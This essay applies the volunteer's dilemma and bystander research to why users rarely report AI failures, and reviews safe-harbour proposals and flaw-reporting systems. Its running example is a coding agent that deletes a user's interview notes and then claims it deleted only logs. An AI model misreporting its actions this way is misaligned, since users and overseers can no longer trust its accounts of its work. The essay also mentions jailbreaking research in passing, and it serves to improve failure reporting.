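None of these experiments involved an AI failure. They also began with somebody asking for help, such as a person heard choking or a student looking for a library. Nobody asks Ines's readers to report anything, and the person who would benefit is a future user they will never meet. A reader who came across the thread alone would therefore be much less likely to write to the company than a lone student was to answer an e-mail.

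For a thread with a thousand readers to have an even chance of producing no report, each reader's chance of reporting must be about 0.07 per cent. In the e-mail experiment, each recipient's chance of responding fell from 36 to 14 per cent as the list grew, a factor of about 2.6. A fall from 36 to 0.07 per cent would be a factor of about 500. Unless diffusion is far stronger among a thousand people than among fifty, most of the silence must come from readers who wouldn't have reported the failure even if they had been the only ones to see it.

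Diffusion can still determine whether a failure gets reported when each reader is unlikely to report it anyway. If each of a thousand readers would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a failure that nobody else had seen, cutting that chance by a factor of 2.6 raises the probability that nobody reports it from 37 to 68 per cent. The same cut would make little difference if each reader started with a 1 in 50 chance, because the thousand readers would still send about eight reports on average.

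A thread also combines conditions that the experiments kept apart. Readers can see one another's replies, as the students in the smoky room could see one another's faces, so jokes and shrugs can persuade them that the failure is normal. But they can't see whether anyone has written to the company, just as the students on the intercom couldn't see who had left the room. A reader who arrives a month later has even more reason to think somebody has already written. Blair and colleagues expect such delays to reduce replies to e-mails for the same reason.

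Because everyone reads the same replies, their decisions are not independent, and the formula can greatly underestimate the probability of silence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in half of all threads a respected member answers first that the user must have made a mistake, and after that nobody reports the failure. In the other half, each of a thousand readers has a one in 200 chance of reporting it. The average reader's chance is then one in 400, for which the formula gives an 8 per cent probability of silence. The actual probability is about 50 per cent, nearly all of it from the threads with the dismissive reply. The smoke experiment suggests that such influence can be strong. In a busy thread about an ambiguous failure, pluralistic ignorance may well prevent more reports than diffusion of responsibility does. Adding readers would not help much there, because they would see the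 same dismissive reply.

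## The volunteer's dilemma: when each observer waits for another

Tomas could also stay silent without feeling any less responsible. Suppose he uses the same agent as Ines, wants it fixed, and would spend an hour on a report if he knew that nobody else would write one. A report from Amira or Joon would help him just as much and save him the hour, so he leaves it to them, and they can leave it to him for the same reason. This is the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann set out as a game in 1985. The players know exactly what is wrong and want it fixed, yet each is less likely to act when there are more players.

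### One report is enough

N people observe a failure. Each decides whether to report it without knowing what the others will do. If at least one person reports it, the developer fixes the flaw and every observer gains a benefit b. Each person who reports also loses an amount c, which is smaller than b. An observer who reports therefore gets b − c for certain, while one who stays silent gets b if somebody else reports and nothing if nobody does.

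The benefit, b, covers everything the observer cares about, including her own use of a repaired agent and any concern for strangers who might lose their files. If the company might ignore the report, b is the value of a fix multiplied by the chance that the report leads to one.

If b = 10 and c = 2, a lone observer reports the failure, because 8 is better than 0. When there are two or more observers, each does better to stay silent if everyone else reports, and to report if nobody else does.

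Suppose the observers are all alike and can't talk to one another. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. There is only one in which all the observers behave alike, called the symmetric equilibrium, and in it each person stays silent with some probability q. People don't decide at random whether to write to a company, but q can also stand for how likely the others think it is that an observer will stay silent.

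An observer leaves her choice to chance only if both options are equally good, since otherwise she would always take the better one. Reporting gives her b − c. Silence gives her b unless all N − 1 others are silent too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). So in equilibrium

b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1)),

which simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b. Each observer therefore stays silent with probability

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)),

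and all N of them stay silent with probability

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

With b = 10 and c = 2, these formulas give the following results.

| Observers | Chance that each one reports | Average number of reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 1.6 | 0.20 |

A failure that a hundred people see is about five times as likely to go unreported as one that two people see, but going from a hundred observers to a thousand makes almost no difference. In equilibrium, the chance that all the other observers stay silent is c/b, whatever the size of the group. Total silence also requires a given observer to stay silent, so its probability is lower than c/b, by a wide margin in small groups and only slightly in large ones. In *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations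 using Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Kwak, Lees and colleagues (2020) express the same limit as the chance that anyone helps an injured person, which falls towards 1 − c/b as the crowd of evacuees grows.

If the thousand readers of Ines's thread were playing this game, they would all stay silent about one time in five. For all of them to stay silent half the time, the burden of reporting would have to be half as large as the benefit each reader gets from a report. For them to stay silent nine times in ten, it would have to be nine-tenths as large. So if long threads about real failures almost never lead to a report, the size of the crowd can't be the whole explanation.

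### What could make silence nearly total

The burden of reporting a failure may outweigh what an observer would gain from a fix. A selfish observer then loses by reporting whatever the others do, so she stays silent even if she is the only one who saw the failure. A report could still be well worth sending for the group. If a hundred people would each gain 10 from a fix and reporting is a burden of 12 to the sender, a single report would leave the group better off by 988, but nobody would send it. The same happens if the burden is only 2 but the company acts on one report in ten, because a report is then worth only 1 to each observer on average.

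Another possibility is that hardly anybody recognises the failure. Diekmann's players all know what they have seen, but the DSEWiki moderator probably took the agents' posts for spam. The game can be extended to cover this, though the calculation that follows is new and unpublished. Suppose each observer recognises the failure with probability r, independently of the others, and those who don't recognise it never report. Those who recognise it know N, r, b and c, but not who else has recognised it.

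If each person who recognises the failure reports it with probability p, then any given observer reports with probability r × p. Someone who has recognised it is indifferent when

(1 − rp)^(N−1) = c/b.

With a hundred observers and c/b = 0.2, this requires rp to be about 0.016, the same chance per observer as in the table. But if only 0.5 per cent of observers recognise the failure, rp can't exceed 0.005 even if all of them report. Someone who recognises it should then always report, since there is a 61 per cent chance that nobody else will. Even so, the failure goes unreported about 61 per cent of the time (0.995^100), because nobody has recognised it rather than because observers are waiting for each other.

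In this case a larger crowd helps, up to a point. If each observer has a 0.5 per cent chance of recognising the failure, the probability that nobody reports it falls from 99.5 per cent with one observer to 61 per cent with a hundred and 20 per cent with about 320. Adding more observers doesn't lower it further, because enough people then recognise the failure to start leaving it to one another. Teaching people to recognise failures has a similar limit. Among a hundred observers, raising the chance of recognition from 0.5 to 1.6 per cent would cut the probability that nobody reports from 61 to 20 per cent, but raising it from there to 50 per cent would not cut it further if people behaved as the game assumes.

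The closest published model is in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty* (Hillenbrand and Winter, 2017), where players don't know how many others are in the game. Someone who recognises a failure is in much the same position, because she doesn't know how many others have recognised it too. The weakest assumption in extending the model this way is that people recognise the failure independently, because one dismissive reply can mislead every reader at once.

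Silence can also sustain itself if the developer acts only when a second user confirms the problem. An observer who reports alone then loses 2 and achieves nothing, so if she expects the others to stay silent, she should stay silent too, whereas she should report if one report were enough. In *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013) find that when groups need several volunteers, a population with none can stay that way, but even a small reward shared among volunteers can get volunteering started.

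### Relying on one person

The game has other equilibria, in which one particular person reports and everyone else stays silent. The reporter would lose 8 by stopping, because nobody would take over, and anyone who joined in would lose 2 and gain nothing. No other combination of definite choices is stable. If two people report, either could avoid losing 2 by stopping, and if nobody reports, anyone could gain by starting. Koh, Kumar and Goh (2024) give this proof in *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* for a version in which volunteers share the burden.

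The group does much better this way. With a hundred observers, everyone gains 10 and the one who reports loses 2, for a total of 998. In the symmetric equilibrium, each person can expect only 8, the same as if everyone reported, for a total of 800.

The difficulty is agreeing on who should report. Hillenbrand and Winter give the example of a barbecue in the park where everyone wants a corkscrew and nobody wants to look for one. They add that these equilibria disappear when players can't be sure who is in the game, because the person everyone relies on may not turn up. On a forum, where members can get to know one another's habits, an occasional absence might matter less. With b = 10 and c = 2, the others will still rely on a regular reporter as long as they expect her to see more than 80 per cent of failures, but then nobody reports the ones she misses. Officially assigning the task to someone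 settles who should report, but it doesn't ensure that the person sees the failure.

There are also equilibria between these extremes, in which some players never volunteer and the rest volunteer with some probability (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018, *Yes, I'll do it*). If 95 of a hundred readers never reported and everybody knew it, the other five would be playing the five-person game, and the probability that nobody reported would fall from 20 to 13 per cent.

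### Observers with different costs

Ines has the session log open and could write a report fairly quickly, but Joon would have to reproduce the failure first. Suppose that the effort of reporting is equivalent to losing 2 points for Ines and 6 for Joon, that a fix is worth 10 points to each of them, and that both know all this. If each reports with some probability, Ines is indifferent between reporting and staying silent only if Joon stays silent 20 per cent of the time, and Joon is indifferent only if Ines stays silent 60 per cent of the time. So Joon reports 80 per cent of the time and Ines only 40 per cent, although reporting takes him three times as much effort.

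This odd result disappears when people don't know how much of a burden reporting is for one another, which is more realistic for a forum. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) uses a model of this kind by the sociologist Jeroen Weesie. In this model, the observers who report are those whose burden, as a share of their benefit, is no higher than the chance that nobody else will report.

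When the cost of reporting varies between observers, a large crowd has an advantage because it is more likely to include someone who can report with almost no effort. Suppose each observer gains a benefit b of 10 if anyone reports, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A lone observer always reports. With two observers, each reports only if their cost is below 5, so the chance that nobody reports is 25 per cent. With five, the cut-off drops to about 2.8 and that chance to 20 per cent. With a hundred, the cut-off is about 0.3 and the chance is about 3 per cent.

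So the probability of silence can rise at first and then fall as the group grows. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024), a theoretical paper, allows for such reversals and shows that the average member is always better off in a larger group. As the group grows, everyone's expected payoff approaches that of a lone observer with the lowest possible cost. In the example that cost is zero, so silence almost disappears. If the lowest possible cost were 2, the probability of silence would settle near 20 per cent again. In a large forum, then, how easily the best-placed member can report matters more than the average cost of reporting.

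### Waiting to see who goes first

Diekmann's players all decide at once, but people who notice a failure can wait to see whether someone else deals with it. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) tested this kind of waiting with 80 participants in Copenhagen. A "victim" started with 20 points, worth real money, and lost one every second until a bystander paid 4 points to stop the loss. The bystanders gained no money by helping. Each chose in advance how many seconds to wait before stepping in if nobody else had.

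| Bystanders | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Victims who got help | Average time until help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 25% | 75% | 5.6 seconds |
| 2 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 92.9% | 4.2 seconds |
| 4 | 11.1% | 35.3% | 98.2% | 3.2 seconds |

(The average times count a victim who never got help as waiting 20 seconds, and the differences between them are not statistically significant.)

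Everyone knew exactly what the victim was losing, so pluralistic ignorance could not have affected the results. Campos-Mercade also argues that diffusion of responsibility explains little of the pattern. If people in larger groups felt less responsible, more of them should have refused to help at all, but most were still willing to help and chose to wait. That seems broadly right, although someone who feels only partly responsible might also wait to see if others help first.

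The game correctly predicted that individuals would wait longer in larger groups, but it also predicted that victims would do worse, when in fact they were more likely to get help. Campos-Mercade attributes this to differences between people. About 30 per cent of the participants never helped in any group. If each bystander has a 30 per cent chance of being such a person, the chance that nobody present would ever help is 30 per cent with one bystander, 9 per cent with two and under 1 per cent with four. The actual shares of victims who got no help were 25, 7 and 2 per cent.

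Two other explanations fit less well. No participant chose to help at once in every round, which makes it less likely that some people helped because they enjoy being the one who helps. Campos-Mercade also found few signs of mistakes, which could have produced early help in larger groups.

Waiting works in the laboratory because participants can see the loss stop once somebody helps. When the same participants played with a running clock that stopped for everyone, 92 per cent of victims with four bystanders got help. A forum reader who waits a week for someone else to write to the company cannot tell whether anyone has, because the report would be private.

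A forum also has no deadline, so a reader can keep putting off a report until they forget about it. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84 per cent succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those cases the volunteer came forward only in the final moments.

### Groups of two to three hundred

Other experiments are closer to Diekmann's original game because everyone decides without seeing what the others do. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the game predicts. The game also predicts that larger groups will more often have no volunteer, but in the experiment this happened less often in larger groups.

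Kopányi-Peuker tested groups of up to about a hundred players. Each of 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia chose once whether to volunteer. If anyone in a group volunteered, everyone in it received 10 euros, and each volunteer paid back 5 or 8 euros. The table compares the share who volunteered with the share the formula predicts.

| Group size | Cost €5: predicted | Cost €5: observed | Cost €8: predicted | Cost €8: observed |
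|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About 100 | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

The formula is nearly right for groups of three at the lower cost. In the largest groups, people volunteered about 30 times as often as predicted at the lower cost and more than 70 times as often at the higher cost. All 16 groups of 15 or more had a volunteer, but the formula predicts that about half of these groups at the lower cost and four-fifths at the higher cost would have no volunteer. Only one group of 39 and one of about a hundred played at each cost, but when a fifth of people volunteer, a group of a hundred will practically always include a volunteer.

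The field experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, with more than 2,000 workers on a German online job site, probably has the setting closest to a forum. The workers first rated 30 online comments for hate speech, which took most of them between 8 and 17 minutes. The researchers then asked for a volunteer from each team to rate 30 more, and promised everyone on the team a bonus of 90 cents if at least one person did. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered, whether they were in teams of 3, 30 or 300, so in a team of 300 about 150 people offered to do work that one person could have done.

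Afterwards, 93 per cent of the workers remembered the size of the team correctly, so they hadn't simply overlooked it. They also responded to incentives. When a worker's bonus depended only on their own work, 68 per cent continued, compared with 27 per cent when there was no bonus.

In some of these experiments, people became less willing to volunteer as the group grew, while in others their willingness hardly changed. None found that larger groups were more likely to end up without a volunteer. Ginzburg (2025) reads the literature similarly in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*. In *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, people were less likely to give money to a recipient when others could give too, yet the recipient ended up with more.

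### Why larger groups find a volunteer

Goeree and colleagues' explanation combines noise in choices with lasting differences between people. In a quantal response equilibrium, people usually pick the better option but sometimes pick the worse one, especially when the two are almost equally good. These occasional choices affect the outcome much more in a group of a hundred than in a group of three. If everyone has at least a 3 per cent chance of reporting, however little they gain from it, all hundred stay silent less than 5 per cent of the time.

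Kopányi-Peuker suggests that players might volunteer less if they could learn from repeated rounds. But Goeree and colleagues' participants played 20 rounds, and larger groups still did better, so inexperience can't fully explain that result.

Ginzburg offers another explanation, in which volunteering takes effort and may not succeed. Participants may have to concentrate to avoid a mistake, for example, or remember to contribute. A larger group can then do better or worse, depending on how quickly effort raises the chance of success. Ginzburg's model is about voters who look up facts and share them with their contacts. Better-connected voters know more about things that are easy to check and less about things that take a lot of work to check. If AI failures are similar, a large forum should be good at reporting a deleted folder and bad at reporting a subtle fault that takes days to diagnose.

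People may also volunteer because they think others will. In the game, someone who expects another person to volunteer has less reason to do so. But participants in Hillenbrand and Winter's laboratory study were more likely to volunteer when they expected someone else to, and so were the online workers studied by Hillenbrand and colleagues. The workers were about half a percentage point more likely to volunteer for each point higher they put the chance that someone else would. Perhaps they wanted to do what they thought was normal, or perhaps people who had already decided to volunteer assumed that others were like them. If expectations do affect volunteering, showing readers that other people have reported failures could encourage them to report too.

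The online workers may have ignored team size because their ratings were for real research. In a further experiment with 338 people, when participants knew the ratings would be used, 73 per cent volunteered in teams of 3 and 64 per cent in teams of 30, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers said that nobody would use the extra ratings, the shares were 72 and 55 per cent, a statistically significant difference. Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that people think less strategically about useful work. The evidence for this is weak, because an experiment of that size can't reliably distinguish a gap of 9 points from one of 17.

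Not knowing the size of the group can make people more willing to volunteer too. Hillenbrand and Winter had 438 people in Bonn play in groups that averaged three members. When participants knew that their group had exactly three members, they volunteered 41 per cent of the time. This rose to 53 per cent when there could be two, three or four members, and to 61 per cent when there could be one, three or five. Game theory predicts an increase, because a player who might be alone has more reason to act. Even when a thousand people have viewed an AI failure, a reader may be the only one who understands what went wrong, which leaves nobody else in a position to report it. Telling readers that others may not have recognised the failure could therefore prompt some of them to report it.

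All these experiments leave out most of the steps between seeing a failure and reporting it. Participants learned the rules, saw a screen asking them to choose, and could volunteer without having to find out whom to tell. If just 20 of Ines's thousand readers reached the point of choosing and were as willing to volunteer as the workers offered no bonus, about five would report the failure, and all 20 would stay silent in only about one in 500 threads. But those workers agreed to repeat a short task they had just finished, whereas a useful report may take a whole evening.

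## The cost of reporting: effort, legal risk and having nobody to tell

Outside the laboratory, someone who wants to report an AI failure has to document it, consider whether the company might object, find out who to tell, and accept that nobody may answer. So far, c has stood for all of these burdens together, but each has its own remedy.

In the volunteer's dilemma, the probability that nobody in a large thread reports the failure is close to c/b, which is 20 per cent when b = 10 and c = 2. As an invented example, suppose Ines's 2 points consist of 1 for documenting the failure, 0.6 for finding a recipient and 0.4 for worry about the consequences. Removing the need to find a recipient would lower the probability to 14 per cent. If c stayed at 2 but she expected the company to act on only half the reports it gets, b would fall to 5 and the probability would rise to 40 per cent, the same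 as if c had doubled.

### Making it happen again

Developers find it much easier to fix a failure that they can reproduce. An AI system may respond differently each time it gets the same instruction, so Ines could repeat her request and see the agent make no mistake. If it deletes the wrong folder in one session out of 50, she has a two in three chance of seeing nothing wrong in 20 attempts. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure, she needs about 150 attempts, which would take five hours at two minutes each. The company may also update the model before she finishes.

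Some companies turn away reports of failures that don't recur reliably. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports from outsiders. Meta's policy excludes some AI problems because they "cannot consistently be reproduced". That rule saves staff time, but a failure in one session out of 50 would happen 20,000 times a day in a product with a million daily sessions.

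Filling in the form also takes effort. For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Longer forms aren't necessarily more useful. Most forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave details such as its version to an open text box.

### Fear of a lawsuit or a ban

The usual figure for legal fear comes from *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a 2016 survey of 414 security researchers by the Awareness and Adoption Group, which was convened by the NTIA, a US government agency. Sixty per cent said the threat of legal action was a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet 92 per cent generally did disclose flaws in coordination with the company or a third party, and only 4 per cent typically told nobody. The group concluded that legal fear was not a barrier in itself, though it might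 change how people disclose. It recruited through the press, social media and personal contacts and expected to reach mostly people who already dealt with disclosure, so it probably missed anyone whom fear had driven out of the field.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that exposes flaws, including jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The terms are meant to stop misuse, but they apply equally to someone who jailbreaks a model to report the weakness. The company can close that person's account, often without giving a reason, or sue them.

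OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Replacing suspended accounts can soon cost hundreds of dollars. Lawsuits seem to be rarer, but they are possible under two US laws, one against unauthorised access to computers and one against breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

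Ines wasn't testing anything, and running the agent again on a dummy folder is ordinary use, so she probably has little to fear from the agent's maker. She has more reason to worry about her employer, because the session log contains the company's code. Legal risk matters more for forum members who provoke failures on purpose, and they may well find the most serious ones.

### The safe harbour proposal

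The 2024 proposal asks companies to make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith and follow their disclosure policies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue these testers and would waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, offer them an appeal, and restore any accounts it had suspended by mistake.

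In return, researchers would test only systems the policy covers, avoid harming users or destroying data, and stop as soon as they came across other people's private information. They would promptly report what they found and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends largely on who decides whether they acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but reserved the "final and sole discretion" to make that decision. This gives researchers little protection, because the company can withdraw the safe harbour whenever a finding embarrasses it. Longpre and colleagues therefore want the decision to rest on whether the researcher followed published rules.

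People who misuse a model could claim to be researchers to get this protection. Under the proposal, a company can judge them afterwards by what they did, and anyone who broke the rules would have no protection. Judging them afterwards works for lawsuits, but an account ban is meant to stop misuse while it is happening. For bans, the proposal suggests that universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers hear appeals. Someone who posts under a pseudonym and has no institution to vouch for them would have to rely on an appeal.

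A company can promise not to sue, but it can't protect anyone from prosecution, which matters for tests of whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures. Its promise also doesn't bind Ines's employer.

### What companies and governments have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, although its exact scope remained unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, published a standard promise for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters agree not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and to support them if a third party sues over authorised work. The promise covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model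 can't authorise tests of that model.

By August 2025, safe harbours were common only among the few companies whose disclosure policies mentioned AI. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67 per cent of those policies and in 18 per cent of the others. Since many companies had no policy, roughly one in five of the 264 companies offered a safe harbour, and some of those clauses may protect only conventional security research.

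Companies still decide much of what outsiders may do. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI selects and commissions its own network of outside testers. Anthropic says in its policy that it supports researchers' right to publish but wants notice first, and the policy allows only the actions needed to prove a vulnerability exists.

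The US government has given AI research less legal protection than conventional security research. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop in January 2026 that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, may not have found a security flaw in the usual sense.

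### Embarrassment and unanswered reports

Joon, who fears being corrected in public, might want to report anonymously, but only 3 of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey allowed it. Anonymity makes it harder to ask follow-up questions, but a form can give the reporter a private page for replies without collecting their name.

The fear of a hostile answer has some basis. Piao and colleagues cite research in which academics who disclosed flaws met with hostility, and other research in which bug hunters complained of slow replies and disputes over how serious their findings were. But these people were mostly challenging a company's security. An ordinary user who reports a deleted folder may be more likely to get an automatic reply than a hostile one.

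Companies often ignore even experts. In the 2016 survey, 95 per cent of researchers expected the company to tell them when it had fixed the problem, but only 58 per cent had received such a notice. More than half had been frustrated while trying to coordinate with a company, and over a quarter had published a flaw because the company missed a deadline for responding. Seventy per cent expected regular communication in return for disclosing a flaw, while only 15 per cent expected money. A company could probably get more reports from this group by replying to reports than by paying for them.

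Publishing a response time is a start. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues read, 65 per cent of those that mention AI made some commitment about how quickly the company would respond, compared with 31 per cent of those that don't. Some of these commitments were vague, such as a promise to reply as soon as possible. A public count of reports received, reports read and problems fixed would better help Tomas judge whether an hour of his time is likely to achieve anything.

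### Looking for an address

Without anyone to report to, even an observer who is willing to make the effort and accept the legal risk can't report a failure. Of the 264 companies in the study by Piao and colleagues, 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The share was 8 per cent among companies that provide models and 68 per cent among makers of data science and machine-learning platforms. Some of the companies without a channel may still read complaints sent to customer support.

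Some reporting channels exclude certain kinds of failure. All nine policies that mention unauthorised access to data accept reports of it. Only three of the 11 that mention jailbreaks accept reports of them, and only one of the seven that mention hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) accepts those. Google explains that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Both are sensible reasons for not paying a bounty, but people can easily take a refusal to pay as a sign that the company doesn't want to hear about the problem.

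Ines's case doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the agent had permission to delete files and only its false account resembles a hallucination. A security team might send her to customer support, which might tell her to change her settings.

### One report for every developer

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that a flaw in one system often exists in similar systems too. Someone who tells only one developer leaves the users of the other systems exposed, but telling every developer takes a long time. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 researchers including Longpre and Appel, proposes a common form and a central office to pass reports on.

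The standard report identifies the system, gives the time of the failure, describes it and explains how to reproduce it. It also names any policy the behaviour violates and, if possible, gives the frequency of the failure, so that people can report failures that happen only occasionally. Ines's report might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Coding agent, version 3.1, desktop program; the model selected in its settings; a disk-access add-on |
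| Time | 14 October, 16:20 |
| What happened | I asked the agent to delete old log files. It also deleted a folder of interview notes, then said it had deleted only logs. |
| Expected behaviour | Delete only the logs and describe correctly what it had deleted |
| How to reproduce | Copy the project, put dummy files in the notes folder, work for two hours, then give the same instruction |
| Frequency | 3 of 20 attempts, starting each time from a saved copy of the long session |
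| Policy or limit broken | My instruction, and the maker's statement that the agent asks before deleting other files |
| Harm so far | One hour of work; I restored the notes from a backup |
| Could an attacker use it? | Unknown |
| Evidence | Session number; log with my employer's code removed |
| Already public? | Yes, in a forum thread |
| Recipients | Maker of the agent, developer of the model, author of the add-on |

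Most of these entries take a few minutes. Measuring the frequency takes longest, and the result is still imprecise, because 3 failures in 20 attempts are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 5 to 36 per cent. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the session number may let staff find the log. A company that accepted the report without a frequency could run the 20 attempts more easily than she could.

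Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) lists rules of engagement for people who go looking for flaws, which include doing no harm to users, protecting privacy and reporting responsibly. Under its safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken these rules. Researchers who followed them would know in advance that they were protected, instead of having to justify their motives to the company afterwards.

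The central office, which the paper calls a Disclosure Coordination Center, would send each report to the developers, hosting sites, app makers and public agencies that need it, and eventually publish it. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay before publication. The FLARE-AI survey found little evidence that developers currently share reports with competitors. An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has a mandate to set up secure channels for sharing information about flaws such as jailbreaks, but a member of an online forum can't tell whether a particular report will be shared through them.

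FLARE-AI puts part of the plan into practice. Its form requires six fields, allows up to 30 and suggests recipients based on the answers. When it launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Reports can go to the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established body that helps companies deal with software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT staff can look for the same flaw in other products and alert their makers. Ines then doesn't have to guess which other agents might delete people's notes, though the staff will take up only the reports they think warrant it.

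### Downloaded models

Suppose Ines downloaded the model her agent uses. This makes reporting easier in some ways. She has no account for the developer to suspend, although a licence may still let the developer withdraw her right to use the model. The model on her disk stays the same until she replaces it, so she can repeat the test next month under the same conditions.

Finding the right recipient becomes much harder. One company trained the original model. A volunteer then fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples) and uploaded the result to a hosting site. Another volunteer wrote the agent software. The fine-tuning examples might have taught the model to tidy up more than it should, or the agent software might have dropped the beginning of a long conversation, including Ines's instruction, before passing the rest to the model.

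She could look for the cause by replacing one part at a time. If the fine-tuned model fails in 15 per cent of attempts and the original failed at the same rate, the original would have only about a 4 per cent chance of getting through 20 attempts without failing, so 20 clean attempts would point to the fine-tuning. She would then have to try the fine-tuned model in different agent software, since the fault might come from the combination of model and software, and few people will do this much work for a stranger's benefit.

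If someone sends the same report to every party that might be responsible, each can assume that another is at fault. Investigating takes effort and everyone gains from the answer, so the recipients face their own volunteer's dilemma, in which each would rather another did the work.

Existing channels cover parts of this chain. Hugging Face is one of nine companies that Piao and colleagues class as active supporters of AI reports, and its policy invites reports of new kinds of threat. Its model pages have a public discussion tab, and projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, usually have a public list of reported problems. Posts in either place reach whoever uploaded the model or code, if that person still checks them. GitHub's disclosure policy covers GitHub's products but excludes some AI problems that the company considers an acceptable risk.

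The developers of the original models differ too. Meta, which publishes the Llama models, describes in some detail which AI problems it will reward people for reporting. But it requires that the problems be consistently reproducible, which would exclude many failures on people's own computers. Many other open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Wei and Heim note that a 2023 Chinese regulation requires AI service providers to give users a way to report problems. It isn't clear that someone who runs a downloaded model abroad is using such a service.

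Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, summarise an October 2026 memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. They argue that because developers can't observe what happens to open-weight models, incident reporting should cover the whole chain of organisations that put a model into use. A rule that applies only to the company that trained the model would not cover the volunteer who altered it or the business that deployed it. They also want public infrastructure that makes reporting easier, and common standards for what a report contains.

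Matias and Zhang wrote the memo for New York State, whose new AI law applies to developers of the largest models. Their argument also applies to smaller models, which can also do damage when they have tools and little supervision. They cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models, running locally, to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

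Hosting sites could probably do the most to put the idea into practice. A fine-tuned model's page often names the original model, so a "report a failure" form there could send copies to both the uploader and the original developer. The form could also ask which agent software was running. It would help to require one recipient to confirm within a set time that it was investigating, since otherwise each might leave the report to the others. FLARE-AI leaves the handling of flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data to future work.

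### Why some cost may be useful

Companies have a reasonable objection to making reports effortless, because somebody has to read them, and a person who has spent an evening reproducing a failure is less likely to be mistaken than one who presses a button in annoyance. The security researchers consulted about FLARE-AI worried that near-identical reports could flood the system, and recipients generally wanted more detail than reporters wanted to give. Programs that automatically write plausible reports make the problem worse.

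The volunteer's dilemma predicts only a few reports per failure, even if reporting becomes much easier. In a large group, the average number of reports is roughly −ln(c/b), where c is the cost of reporting and b is the benefit each person gets if anyone reports. When c/b is 0.2, the average is 1.6. Cutting the cost to a tenth raises it only to about 3.9, because each person still expects others to report. But the online workers in the field experiment volunteered far more often than the game predicts, and the game leaves out people who mistake normal behaviour for a failure.

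Suppose a company can read 100 reports a day and receives 10 good ones and 90 mistaken ones. It then makes reporting so easy that good reports double to 20 and mistaken ones quadruple to 360. If staff pick 100 of the 380 at random, they read about five good ones, half as many as before. In this invented example, making reporting easier does harm unless the company can sort the reports first or hire more readers. Sorting software could group duplicates, which would also show how many people ran into the same failure.

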